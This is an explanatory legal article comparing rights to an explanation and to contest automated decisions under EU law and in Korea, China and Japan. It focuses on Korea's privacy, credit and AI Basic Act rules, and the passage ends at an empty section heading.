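# Rights to an explanation of automated decisions in Korea, China and Japan: the law and the practice

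## What is a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and how did it reach East Asia?

A right to an explanation of an automated decision legally entitles a person to have an organisation explain a decision that its software made by processing data about them, such as whether to lend them money or invite them to an interview. Laws that grant the right usually let the person dispute the decision as well. The European Union wrote the best-known version. Korea and China have put their own versions into statute since 2020, but Japan has not.

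An Austrian case illustrates what such a claim involves. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, describes how a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of poor credit standing. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in them. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. The customer went back to court to enforce that ruling, and the enforcing court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose, because it was unsure.

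The customer had a statutory right and a final judgment applying it, but was still litigating over what the explanation should contain. Because of gaps like this, it is useful to distinguish what a statute requires, what a regulator advises, what a company publishes and what a person who asks receives.

### Kinds of explanation

A general explanation is an account of how a system works for everyone. Dun & Bradstreet could have given one by publishing a web page on what its ratings are for, which kinds of data count most, and how it gets from a lender's query to a score. Even if the page were accurate, the customer still wouldn't know why they were refused. For that they would need an individual explanation, which is an account of why one person received a particular result.

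The Court called for an explanation of the individual decision. The controller (the organisation that decides how to process personal data) must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. The Court suggested that the controller could do this by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the outcome. Handing over the algorithm alone does not meet the requirement, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough.

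General explanations are much easier to give, since one text serves everybody and needn't reveal much. The German credit agency SCHUFA offered something close to this in the dispute behind the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA passed it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. Someone given only this outline can judge whether credit scoring seems a reasonable practice, but can't tell whether an entry she disputes led the lender to refuse her the loan.

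Trade secrecy also affects who gets to see the explanation. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a company which considers the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may have. National law can't automatically deny people access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Other rules require disclosure directly to the state, such as China's algorithm filing, which obliges companies to register certain algorithms and generative AI services with the authorities. Even with strict filing rules, a regulator may therefore know a good deal about a scoring system while refused applicants know nothing about it.

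Contestation is separate from explanation and covers any means of challenging a decision, including supplying new facts, asking for a review, refusing the result, complaining to a regulator or suing. A bank can give clear reasons but no way to appeal, while a delivery platform can offer a suspended courier an appeal form but no reasons, so that the courier has to guess what to argue against. The Court of Justice linked the two by holding that the explanation must let the person understand the decision *and* challenge it. This gives some idea of how much explanation is enough, because an explanation falls short if the person can't use it to spot a mistake or make a counter-argument.

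Most of these rights start with a request, so they don't help people who don't know that software made the decision. For example, a two-line rejection email may not show a job applicant whether a recruiter or software rejected the application. If software scored it and nobody looked at it, the applicant may be able to demand reasons, a human review, or both, but if a recruiter read it and disliked it, the applicant has no claim under rules on automated decisions.

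Lawmakers have mostly relied on notices to tell people about automated decisions. Under the EU rules, a controller must tell people about automated decision-making around the time it obtains their data, and again if they ask what data it holds on them. Korean controllers must publish their criteria and procedures where people can easily find them. Both are weaker than a line in the rejection email itself. A notice given when data is collected tends to end up in a privacy policy, weeks before any decision is made, and Korea's privacy regulator reported in 2023 that 62.2% of the public do not read consent notices in detail.

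### The European model

The EU rules are part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard examples, from the GDPR's preamble, are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. A decision in which no human takes a substantive part is a fully automated decision.

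A controller may still decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, in the preamble, but not in Article 22. Recitals guide the reading of an EU law but do not create rights on their own. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR entitled people only to general information about a system, given before any decision. Other scholars thought that the articles on notice and access, read together with the recital, gave people a right to an individual explanation. The 2025 ruling recognised a right to an individual explanation as part of the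 right of access.

A second dispute was whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right to object. If it is a prohibition, a company that lets software alone refuse loans, with no exception to rely on, breaks the law whether or not anybody complains. If it is a right to object, the practice is lawful until someone affected objects. The word "right" in the article favours the second reading, but the EU's data protection authorities adopted the first in guidelines of 2017, and they had decent arguments. It would be odd to let people object to a decision to which they had explicitly consented, when they could just withdraw consent. And an objection would normally lead to a human reviewing the case, which the safeguards already promise people under the exceptions for contract and consent, so it is hard to see what those exceptions would be for.

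In *OQ v Land Hessen* the Court of Justice of the EU sided with the authorities. It held that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle", which individuals don't have to invoke. The prohibition therefore protects the applicant with the two-line email even if they don't know the decision was automated, whereas a right to object would help only after they found out.

In the same case, SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions. The clients generally could not explain a score because they didn't know how it was calculated. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, a person could find nobody who both owed an explanation and was able to give it. The Court therefore held that the score itself is a decision where the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low led banks to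 refuse the loan almost every time.

The European Commission has since proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, says the aim is to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also describes a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Both organisations criticise the package. The member states seem to have been unenthusiastic too. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and the change is not in the long list of GDPR simplifications in a June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU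 announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the prohibition remains in force while they negotiate a final text with the Parliament.

### From Europe to Korea, China and Japan

Korea's legislature enacted its counterpart, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), on 14 March 2023, before either of the two European rulings. The drafters worked from Article 22 of the GDPR when it was still unclear whether that article contained a right to an explanation and whether it was a prohibition, so they had to decide both points for the Korean law.

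Korea's law goes further on explanation than the European wording it was modelled on. In the translation that the compliance firm Prighter gives in *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, the body of the statute expressly lets a person request an explanation of an automated decision. For the use of automated decisions, Korea chose a right to object, which leaves more to the person affected than a ban would. Companies may decide by "a completely automated system" until someone affected refuses the result, and the right to refuse applies only if the decision significantly affects that person's rights or duties. Nine months after Korea made this choice, the Court of Justice read the European original as a ban.

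Trade is one reason to copy the EU, though it can't be the only one. If the European Commission finds a country's data protection "adequate", companies can send personal data there from Europe without extra safeguards. But the Commission had already made that finding for Korea in December 2021, more than a year before Article 37-2. Japan has the same status, renewed in 2023 according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a practice guide by the law firm Mori Hamada, and it has no equivalent article. The Korean government's stated reasons were to give citizens rights they could actively use and to build trust in how companies and public bodies handle data.

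China had legislated earlier, in its Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021. Part of Article 24, in Prighter's translation, reads much like the GDPR. Where an automated decision significantly affects someone's rights and interests, they may demand an explanation and reject a decision made *only* by automated means. The rest of the article has no parallel in the GDPR's Article 22. It forbids unreasonable differences in the prices and terms that software offers to different people, and it requires companies that use software to target marketing to provide an untargeted option or an easy way to refuse. These rules address online shopping more than credit or hiring, so the Chinese provision is not just a reworded version of the European one.

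The main dates are as follows.

| Date | Measure | What it brought |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Korea: amendment of the credit information law | A right to an explanation of automated credit evaluations |
| November 2021 | China: PIPL takes effect | Explanation and refusal of significant automated decisions |
| March 2022 | China: rules on recommendation algorithms take effect | Algorithm filing |
| March 2023 | Korea: PIPA Article 37-2 (in force March 2024) | Explanation and refusal of fully automated decisions in general |
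| August 2023 | China: rules on generative AI take effect | Filing for certain generative AI services |
| May 2025 | Japan: AI Promotion Act | The country's first statute devoted to AI |
| January 2026 | Korea: AI Basic Act takes effect | Duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI in listed fields that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights |
| July 2026 | Japan: amendment of the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) | Easier use of data for AI development, stronger enforcement |

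Japan may not be catching up with its neighbours on explanations, despite its new AI law and reformed privacy law. The privacy reform mostly had other purposes. Jiji Press, in *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026), reported that the upper house enacted it on 10 July to loosen restrictions on using personal data for AI while strengthening safeguards against misuse. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), covers surcharges, children's data, biometric data and new exceptions to consent, but mentions no right to an explanation of an automated decision. Most of the amendment has yet to take effect, and the government can set the date as late as 17 July 2028.

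Several regulators oversee these laws. In Korea, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) enforces PIPA, the Financial Services Commission oversees the credit law, and the Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for the AI Basic Act, so a loan refused by a bank's AI could in principle concern all three. In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) takes the lead on personal data and algorithm filing. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) enforces the APPI and, according to Chambers, issues the data protection guidelines for finance jointly with the Financial Services Agency. The comparison covers mainland China but not Hong Kong or Taiwan, which have their own privacy statutes.

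## What can a person demand under Korea's privacy and credit laws?

Article 37-2 of Korea's PIPA, which applies to companies and public bodies in general, lets people ask the controller to explain a fully automated decision, ask for a review after supplying new information, or refuse the decision. The conditions for refusal are much stricter, and a customer probably can't meet them in most everyday transactions. Credit evaluations have their own, older provision, Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act.

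### Explanation, review and refusal

The first paragraph of Article 37-2 lets people refuse automated decisions that significantly affect them, unless the controller makes the decision on the basis of consent, a statute or a contract. The second paragraph, in Prighter's translation, lets people "request explanation, etc." of an automated decision, even if its effect is not significant or it is based on one of those three grounds. Under the third, the controller must respond by not applying the decision or by taking other steps, such as having a human redo it or explaining it, unless it has a compelling reason not to. The fourth requires controllers to publish their criteria and procedures, and the fifth leaves the details to a presidential decree.

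The decree settles what "etc." means. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* translates it as it stood in March 2024. The decree allows a person to submit an opinion, for example by adding personal information, and requires the controller to review whether it can take the opinion into account. Article 37-2 itself doesn't mention a review. The government created that right by decree, so presumably it could also narrow it by decree.

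In September 2024, the PIPC issued a public notice on the measures that controllers must take and a guide to people's rights, according to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*. The notice has a legal basis that the guide lacks, because the decree delegates the details of those measures to the PIPC. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC Guide on data subject's rights concerning automated decision making* describes the guide as covering what counts as an automated decision and what organisations should publish about the ones they make.

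| Claim | Effect on the person's rights or duties | If a consent form, contract or statute made the automation clear beforehand | What the controller must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Some effect, but a significant one for an individual explanation | Still available | Explain the result, the main data, the main criteria and the procedure |
| Review | Some effect | Still available | Consider the person's opinion and report the outcome |
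| Refusal | Significant effect | Not available | Stop applying the decision, or have a human redo it |

None of the three claims applies to government decisions that are "automatic dispositions" under Korea's general law on public administration, because Article 37-2 excludes them from its definition of automated decisions. A permit refusal made entirely by an agency's system would probably be excluded. Public bodies also make other kinds of decisions, such as whom to hire, and the PIPC has told them in its guidelines on AI in public institutions to set up a process for people to object and request explanations and reviews.

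Which effects count as significant is less clear. In its 2024 guidance on the decree, the PIPC listed several considerations: whether the decision concerns life, physical safety or fundamental rights; whether it takes away a right or makes it unusable; whether it imposes duties that are hard to accept; whether the restriction continues; and whether the person can avoid or undo the effect. Most of these support the case of a courier whose account a platform permanently closes. A rejected job applicant has a weaker case because they had no right to the job. Unlike the GDPR, the Korean text mentions only rights and duties, so the applicant may have to argue that the rejection affected a fundamental right.

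### When is a decision fully automated?

Whether a decision is fully automated depends on whether a person with the authority to decide took a real part in it. Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법 시행령」 개정안 국무회의 의결* (2024), a Korean law firm's note on the decree, explains how the PIPC applies this test. A decision is still fully automated if an employee merely signs off on what the software produced, but not if an authorised employee considers the output as one factor and then makes up their own mind.

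The PIPC also requires that the controller make the final decision and that the decision directly affect the person's rights or duties. This rules out personalised advertising and news recommendations, since the user chooses what to click on. It also rules out simple identity checks. Under the PIPC's draft notice, the system must also extract meaningful information by analysing or otherwise processing personal data, according to *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치 기준」 행정예고* (2024), a note by another law firm, Hwawoo. Estimating how likely someone is to commit fraud meets this condition, but comparing a password with a stored one doesn't.

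Companies can use the test to stay outside the law's scope. Shin & Kim point out to their clients that neither the rights nor the duties apply if an authorised person really decides with the help of the system's output, or if the customer makes the final choice. This is sound legal advice and not necessarily bad for customers, who may well prefer a human decision. But an outsider can't easily tell a careful reviewer from one who approves two hundred results an hour. The second reviewer is arguably just signing off, so the customer should have a claim, but the customer would first need to find out how the reviewer works.

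The law is harder to apply to decisions made in several stages, such as recruitment. The Human Resources Development Service of Korea found in 2023 that 62% of companies with at least 1,000 employees used AI in recruitment, and that 20% relied on it alone to screen application documents. Suppose software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and managers interview the other 100. No human took part in rejecting the 900. But Article 37-2 refers to a completely automated *system*, whereas the GDPR refers to a *decision* based solely on automated processing. If the system is the whole recruitment process, it includes the managers and is only partly automated, so none of the 900 has a claim.

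The PIPC rejected this reading in its 2024 guidance. If a company rejects an applicant after only an AI interview, the PIPC treats the rejection as fully automated, whatever humans do at later stages. This seems sensible, since the law is meant to protect people subject to decisions made only by software, but it fits the statute's wording rather badly. The wording comes from the law on public administration, and the Ministry of Government Legislation doesn't regard a partly automated system as completely automated under that law. Korean courts also don't have to follow a regulator's guidance. In 2015 the Supreme Court declined to recognise the legality of a guideline from the financial supervisor. An employer could therefore contest the PIPC's reading, and a small change to the statute would remove the doubt.

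A similar problem arises when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The law firm Yulchon describes an automated decision as a *final* decision that affects someone's rights or obligations (*New data protection rules in South Korea*, Ius Laboris, 2024). A vendor that scores job applicants for an employer could argue, as SCHUFA did, that it only supplies scores. The Korean definition makes it harder to reject that argument as the Court of Justice did. Credit is an exception, because people can turn to the credit bureaus directly.

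### One request from start to finish

If a delivery platform's software suspends a courier's account for suspected fraud and nobody at the platform looks at the case, the courier will want to know the reason for the suspension and to get back to work.

The courier can find out how to make a request on the platform's website, where the platform has to publish the procedure. The decree doesn't allow a harder procedure than the one the platform used to collect the courier's data. For example, a platform that signs up couriers through an app in ten minutes can't insist on a form sent by registered post. Unless it has a good reason not to, the platform must accept requests through the same channel it used to collect the data.

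The platform then has 30 days to act. If it has justifiable grounds, it can extend this twice, by up to 30 days each time, after telling the courier why. The longest lawful wait is therefore 90 days, and the decree doesn't require the platform to lift the suspension in the meantime. For a courier who depends on deliveries for a living, three months without income could make a successful challenge worth very little.

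If the courier asks for an explanation, it must be "concise and meaningful" and include four things:

- the result;
- the main types of personal data that the system used;
- the main criteria, such as how those types of data affected the result;
- the procedure, such as how the system processed the main data.

The platform might reply that it suspended the account because the system detected probable fraud. It might also explain that the system used location records, delivery times and customer complaints, gave the most weight to location records, and compares each courier's records with typical routes. According to Ius Laboris, the platform needn't go into much technical detail. The PIPC's draft notice requires it to explain the decision to each person individually, and to select the information that is meaningful to that person instead of sending everything it has.

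This is an individual explanation, but a fairly thin one. The decree requires the platform to disclose the *types* of data, so it may be able to leave out which location record on which day aroused suspicion. The courier can fill part of the gap by using the right, which everyone has, to ask a controller for access to the personal data it holds on them. The controller normally has 10 days to respond. Together, the two answers might show the courier that their phone's GPS placed them across the river from a customer's flat at noon on Tuesday. The decree doesn't mention combining the two rights, and few couriers are likely to think of it.

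It is also unclear what makes a criterion "main". A simple scoring formula lists the weight of each criterion, but a deep neural network has no such list. For a large language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, working out which inputs mattered most can take a lot of extra computation and still give only an approximate answer. Neither the statute nor the decree specifies how accurate an explanation must be, or what the person should be able to do with it. The right to a review suggests that the explanation should give the courier enough to write a useful opinion, which would resemble the European standard.

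The decree doesn't fully fit this idea, because when a decision doesn't significantly affect the person, the controller may answer with general information of the kind it has already published. People can still request a review of such decisions, but they would have to do it without knowing what counted in their own case. The exception is understandable, because otherwise someone could demand a personal account of why an app retouched a photo in a certain way. But the controller is the first to judge how significant the effect is, and it has less work to do if it finds that the effect is small.

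To request a review, the courier submits new information, such as a repair bill showing that the phone's GPS was broken that week. The platform must consider whether it can take this into account, then report whether it did and what the result was. Under the draft notice that Hwawoo summarise, the platform must also add or correct the data, process the case again and re-examine the considerations that affected the courier. The decree doesn't say that a human must do any of this, so under its text a platform could run the same software on the corrected data and send out the new result.

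A person reviews the case only if the courier refuses the decision. The platform must then either stop applying the decision or have a person process the case again, and must report the outcome. Under the draft notice, the platform would normally suspend the decision, but would not have to if a person reprocessed the case. Lee & Ko, the Korean law firm that covers the decree for Chambers, describes human reprocessing as something the affected person requests, but the decree seems to let the controller choose between the two responses.

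It matters who chooses between the two remedies, because which one helps more depends on the person's situation. If the platform stops applying the suspension, the courier can work again. If an employer stops applying an automated rejection, the applicant still has only an undecided application and needs a person to review it. The reviewer may reach the same result as the software, because refusing a decision doesn't entitle anyone to a better one.

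The platform can refuse any of these requests on justifiable grounds. The decree's example is a risk of unfairly harming another person's life, body, property or other interests. A platform might reasonably argue that a detailed explanation would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection and so harm its customers. The draft notice went further by including the controller's own interests. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on PIPC standards for actions by personal information processors* describes a balance between the disadvantages to the person and the benefits to the controller. Trade secrets could plausibly count among the controller's interests, and the company does the first weighing itself. The European procedure, which leaves the weighing to a court or supervisory authority, looks more trustworthy.

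A platform that refuses a request must give its reasons in writing without delay. It must also offer a way to object, consider the objection and report what it did, as Lee & Ko explain. If the platform ignores its duties, the PIPC can fine it up to 30 million won, according to Hwawoo.

### What controllers must publish in advance

The decree requires a controller to publish five things, usually on its website:

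- that it makes automated decisions, for what purpose and about whom;
- the main types of personal data it uses and how they relate to the decisions;
- what the system takes into account and how it processes the main data;
- if it processes sensitive data or data about children under 14, why it does so and exactly which items;
- that people can refuse a decision or request an explanation or review, and how.

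The controller has to use standardised and systematic terms that people can easily understand, and may add videos or diagrams. A controller that has no website, or doesn't need to keep people continuously informed, can instead tell them in writing beforehand.

This is a decent general explanation, and people can read it before they apply for anything. A journalist or a union could compare what several platforms publish without making a request. It helps the courier less, because the decree doesn't require the platform to send the person a message when it makes the decision.

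### How consent and contracts remove the right to refuse

Read literally, the exception in the first paragraph of Article 37-2 removes the right to refuse whenever the controller relies on the person's consent, a statute or a contract with the person, which are three of PIPA's legal bases for processing personal data. Two Korean law firms, Shin & Kim and Yulchon (the latter in Ius Laboris), describe a somewhat narrower exception. They say the right disappears if the controller told people clearly beforehand, through a consent form, a contract or the like, that it would make automated decisions, or if a statute clearly provides for them. People can still demand an explanation or a review in every case.

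Even the narrower rule covers most ordinary commerce. Borrowers sign a credit agreement, couriers accept a platform's terms, job applicants tick a box to submit a form, and people who buy insurance or a phone plan usually sign an agreement and tick a box. Any of these companies can add a clear sentence about automated decisions to its standard documents, and everyone who accepts them loses the right to refuse such decisions. Most people won't notice the sentence, and a customer who does can rarely strike it out and still get the service.

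The remaining cases are mixed. In some, the company forgot the sentence or buried it. A person who suspects this can use the right of access to find out whether they gave consent and what they consented to. In others, the person never dealt with the company. Korean law allows companies to scrape personal data from the web, with some exceptions, and the PIPC accepted in 2021 that a company could collect a messenger conversation with the consent of only one participant. The other participant keeps the right to refuse decisions based on the conversation, but is unlikely to know that anyone has made one. In still other cases, the controller relies on a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that the exception doesn't mention.

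The GDPR has nearly the same three exceptions as Korean law, but a European company that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person have a human intervene. A Korean company in the same position owes an explanation and a review, and the software may be able to carry out the review. For most customers, this is probably the largest practical difference between the two laws.

The PIPC is working on a reform that could shift the boundary. In August, the PIPC (2026) held a public consultation on adapting the privacy framework to AI. In November, the journalist 최 (2026) reported that the commission would present a plan in December to reduce repeated consent requests and let companies use other legal bases for ordinary data. Sensitive data, such as health and biometric data, would still need separate consent.

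The effect on refusals depends on which basis replaces consent. If companies switch to contract, nothing changes, because the exception covers contracts too. If they switch to legitimate interest, and the legislature leaves Article 37-2 as it is, their customers would gain a right to refuse that they now lose by consenting. The public might welcome that. In an online discussion that the PIPC held with 1,333 participants, 94% thought that a clear notice and the freedom to refuse at any time mattered more than prior consent. People who join such discussions are hardly a random sample, but the majority was large.

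### Is a right to refuse worse than a ban?

The main objection to the Korean choice is that it leaves the work to the person affected. They must discover the decision, show that it was fully automated and affected them significantly, and then object, possibly after the damage has happened. Software can decide thousands of cases in the time one person takes to find the right web page. People who know little about their rights, or have little time, benefit least.

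The usual objection to a ban, that it would be expensive and hold back useful technology, is weaker in Korea because statutes, contracts and consent already exempt most decisions from the right to refuse. A ban with the same exceptions would apply only to the rest. Many of those would be decisions about people who had no dealings with the company, who are the least able to object for themselves. A ban limited to such cases would cost business little and do some good.

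There is still a reasonable case for the Korean design. A ban also covers decisions that nobody minds, such as instant approvals, and a company may have to employ people to confirm results that the recipients were happy with. Under a right to refuse, staff can concentrate on the cases where somebody is unhappy. Korea's express right to an explanation also isn't limited to significant decisions. A Korean in the position of the Austrian phone customer could point to a list of four things that the explanation must contain, whereas the Austrian had to go to court over its contents.

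The European authorities' argument from consent is also weaker in Korea. Under PIPA, people consent to a controller collecting and using their data for a purpose, and they could reasonably still object to what software later concludes from the data. This supports choosing a right over a ban. But it also makes the carve-out harder to defend, because people lose the right to refuse decisions they never specifically agreed to. The requirement of clear advance notice only partly addresses this, because people can be told about a practice without agreeing to it.

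If Korea wanted to strengthen the law, requiring a human to carry out the review when a decision has a significant effect would help more people than a ban would. It would reach the customers whom the carve-out leaves with no human involved.

### Credit evaluations

Besides the right to an explanation of an automated credit evaluation, Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act lets people submit information they consider favourable, and ask to have data corrected or deleted and the result recalculated. Under Article 6 of PIPA, special provisions on personal data in other statutes take precedence (KLRI, *Personal Information Protection Act*, 2011), so someone with a complaint about a credit score would start with the credit law.

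The credit law is more concrete than PIPA. It lists what the explanation must cover, including the result, the main criteria and an outline of the underlying information, whereas PIPA leaves the list to its enforcement decree. Asking for a recalculation is also more definite than asking a controller to consider whether it can take an opinion into account. Someone whose score is low because a bureau recorded a debt they have since paid can ask for the correction and then a new score. Someone with an accurate but short record can submit evidence of their reliability.

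The credit law doesn't include a right to refuse the evaluation. The right to refuse in PIPA might apply instead, since PIPA governs whatever other statutes leave open. But a borrower has nearly always consented to a credit check or applied for a contract, so PIPA's exception for such cases would usually apply.

Credit is probably the easiest field in which to explain automated decisions. A credit score estimates only how likely a person is to repay, and bureaus have traditionally calculated it with fairly simple models. The National Assembly Research Service reported in 2022 that people commonly asked why they had their current rating or why it had dropped, how they could improve it, and why the bureaus' ratings differed. A bureau can answer these questions without revealing its formula. Regulators could use the answers as models for explanations under PIPA, though a system that evaluates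 video interviews will be harder to explain.

Few people ask for an explanation. According to the same report, people used this right against credit bureaus 36,224 times between 2018 and the first half of 2022, compared with about 3.8 million enquiries about individual credit scores, a ratio of just under 1%. The count starts before the 2020 amendment, so it can't all reflect Article 36-2. The comparison may also understate demand, since many people who look up a score are probably content with it. A better measure would be the share of refused borrowers who ask for an explanation, which these figures don't give. Still, the figures suggest that companies have little reason to expect many requests under PIPA, where most decisions matter less to people than their credit rating.

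The right to submit favourable information should most help people with little financial history. Jang, in *인공지능(AI) 기반 신용평가 시스템(CSS) 규제 방향 연구*, studies how AI credit scoring affects this group. AI can widen their access to finance, but it also leads lenders to use more non-financial information, which Jang links to intrusions on privacy and unfair discrimination. Jang calls for stronger remedies and a larger role for expert human loan reviewers. AI scoring may also weaken the right in Article 36-2. When scores depended mostly on debts and repayments, borrowers had a fair idea of what would count as favourable. It is much harder to guess what to submit when a model also uses non-financial data, so borrowers need a good explanation first.

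## What does Korea's AI Basic Act add?

The AI Basic Act covers some decisions that PIPA misses, because it can apply even when a human takes part in the decision. It also sets out the principle that people affected by AI should get an explanation. But most of its specific duties fall on businesses that supply AI, and they owe these duties to their customers. If a bank buys software to screen loan applicants, the supplier owes these duties to the bank, not to the applicants.

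### What is high-impact AI?

The Act's duties on explanation apply to high-impact AI. Under Article 2, an AI system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of ten listed fields (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The fields include drinking water, medical devices, the assessment of school pupils and public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service. The government can add more by decree. The most relevant field here is "judgments or evaluations" with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments".

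This wording is broader than PIPA's. It doesn't require full automation, so it can still cover a system when a loan officer is involved. It also covers evaluations, not just decisions. A vendor that only scores job applicants can argue under PIPA that it doesn't make decisions, but under the Basic Act the scoring can be high-impact.

The Ministry of Science and ICT has narrowed the definition in its guidelines. In the newspaper column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at Hwawoo, explains that the ministry applies two tests. The system must fall within a listed field, and its effect must be serious enough, judged by the scale and frequency of the risk, the consequences of a malfunction and how far humans really intervene. Software that corrects typing errors in CVs would fail the second test, while software that ranks applicants in effect picks who is rejected. Lee warns companies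 that a human signature on the final decision won't help them much if the signer just copies the ranking.

Park (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University, describes a narrower category in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. Park writes that the guideline covers hiring only if it is fully automated, but covers certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects. The ministry has also said that few current uses qualify apart from highly autonomous cars. If Park is right, the Act's main advantage over PIPA applies to some loan reviews but to very few hiring decisions. A court could still apply the statute's wider wording, because the guidelines are "interpretive rather than legally binding", as the law firm ZwillGen notes in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

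Under Article 33, a business must check whether its AI is high-impact before providing it, and can ask the ministry to confirm the answer. The article doesn't give people affected by the AI this option, even if they suspect that the business has wrongly decided that its AI isn't high-impact.

### A principle and a plan

Under the principle in Article 3, as paraphrased by phapluatphattrien.vn, a Vietnamese legal website, affected persons must receive "clear and meaningful explanations, within technical and reasonable limits", of the main criteria and principles behind the AI's final result. This resembles an individual explanation, but the paraphrase doesn't identify who has to give it. KLRI's English list of the Act's articles puts Article 3 under the heading "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities", and has no article on individual requests or appeals.

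The more specific duty is in Article 34. In Park's translation, a business that provides high-impact AI, or a product or service using it, must "formulate and implement an explanation plan". The plan has to cover three things:

- the final results, "to the extent technically feasible";
- the main criteria that the AI used to reach them;
- an overview of the data used to develop and run the AI.

The last item goes beyond the four things that PIPA requires in an explanation. It could help a freelancer whom a lender has turned down, for example. If the overview shows that the developer trained the model almost entirely on data about salaried employees, the freelancer has a reason to question how it assessed irregular income.

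According to Shin & Kim, the business must post the main points of the plan on its website or at its premises, but may leave out trade secrets. It must also post the names and contact details of the people who supervise the AI, and keep the supporting documents for five years. This gives the public a general explanation and someone to write to, but neither the article nor the posting rule requires the supervisor to answer a letter about one refused loan.

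A business must carry out its plan as well as write it, so its obligations depend heavily on what it promises in the plan. A company that promises to explain each rejection within two weeks and then ignores an applicant has arguably failed to implement its plan. A company whose plan is a page of frequently asked questions may comply by keeping the page online. PIPA and its decree leave companies much less discretion, because they fix the contents of an explanation and the deadline for giving it.

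When several businesses share the work, the ministry's guideline says that the developer prepares the basis for explaining results and the overview of training data, while the business offering the service decides what to explain and explains it. The service business therefore needs material from the developer. Lee Keun-woo points out in another column, *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (2026), that the decree lets it ask for the material but obliges the developer only to "endeavour" to cooperate. Lee advises companies to secure the documents by contract. A small firm buying from a large developer may not have the bargaining power to do so.

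It is unclear whether an individual can enforce any of this. Some provisions suggest so, since Article 3 refers to explanations that affected persons must receive, and Article 34 binds the businesses it covers. The ministry can also issue a corrective order, so a complaint to it might indirectly produce an explanation, though it is holding back most investigations and fines during a grace period of at least a year. However, the person has no set procedure or deadline to rely on, and Article 34 says that the minister "may recommend" compliance with the detailed measures, which is weak wording to base a claim on. An overview of the Act from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, presents the specific duties on businesses as the means of achieving the principle in Article 3. This reading seems more likely, and it implies that Article 3 helps courts and officials interpret the other duties but gives nobody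 a claim by itself. Civil-society groups raised the problem early, and APC (2025) listed inadequate rights and remedies for affected persons among the main controversies over the Act.

### Who has to be told that AI is involved?

Article 31 requires a business to notify users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI. Under the decree, it can do this in its terms of use, in a manual, on packaging, on the screen or on a sign in a shop. It may not have to give notice if the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

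The main problem is how the Act defines "users". A user is someone who receives an AI product or service, while someone the AI has an effect on is an "affected person". Park gives an example in which one company develops hiring software, a second resells it, a third uses it to recruit, and a person applies for a job there. The ministry places the duties on the first two companies and treats the third as the user. The vendors must therefore inform and protect the employer, which already knows it bought hiring software. Nobody has to notify the applicant, who is only an affected person.

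The ministry read the Act as applying mainly to the AI industry because companies in every industry use AI on their customers and staff, and regulating them all would have imposed large costs. But the employer meets the applicant, knows the circumstances and can change the decision, so it is much better placed to explain it than a developer who has never heard of the applicant. A commentary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, objected that hospitals, employers and banks wouldn't have to explain their use of AI at all. Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, a Korean advocacy group, made the same criticism in an interview with 김성이 (2026), *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, and called the exemption the Act's biggest problem.

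One of the duties does mention affected people. Article 35 requires businesses to "endeavor" to assess in advance how high-impact AI will affect people's fundamental rights. According to Park, a business that fails to do so faces no corrective order or fine. The ministry's guideline also recommends considering affected persons when designing protections for users, and collecting their opinions once or twice every six months, but Park finds no basis in the statute for this advice.

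### The lender that builds its own AI

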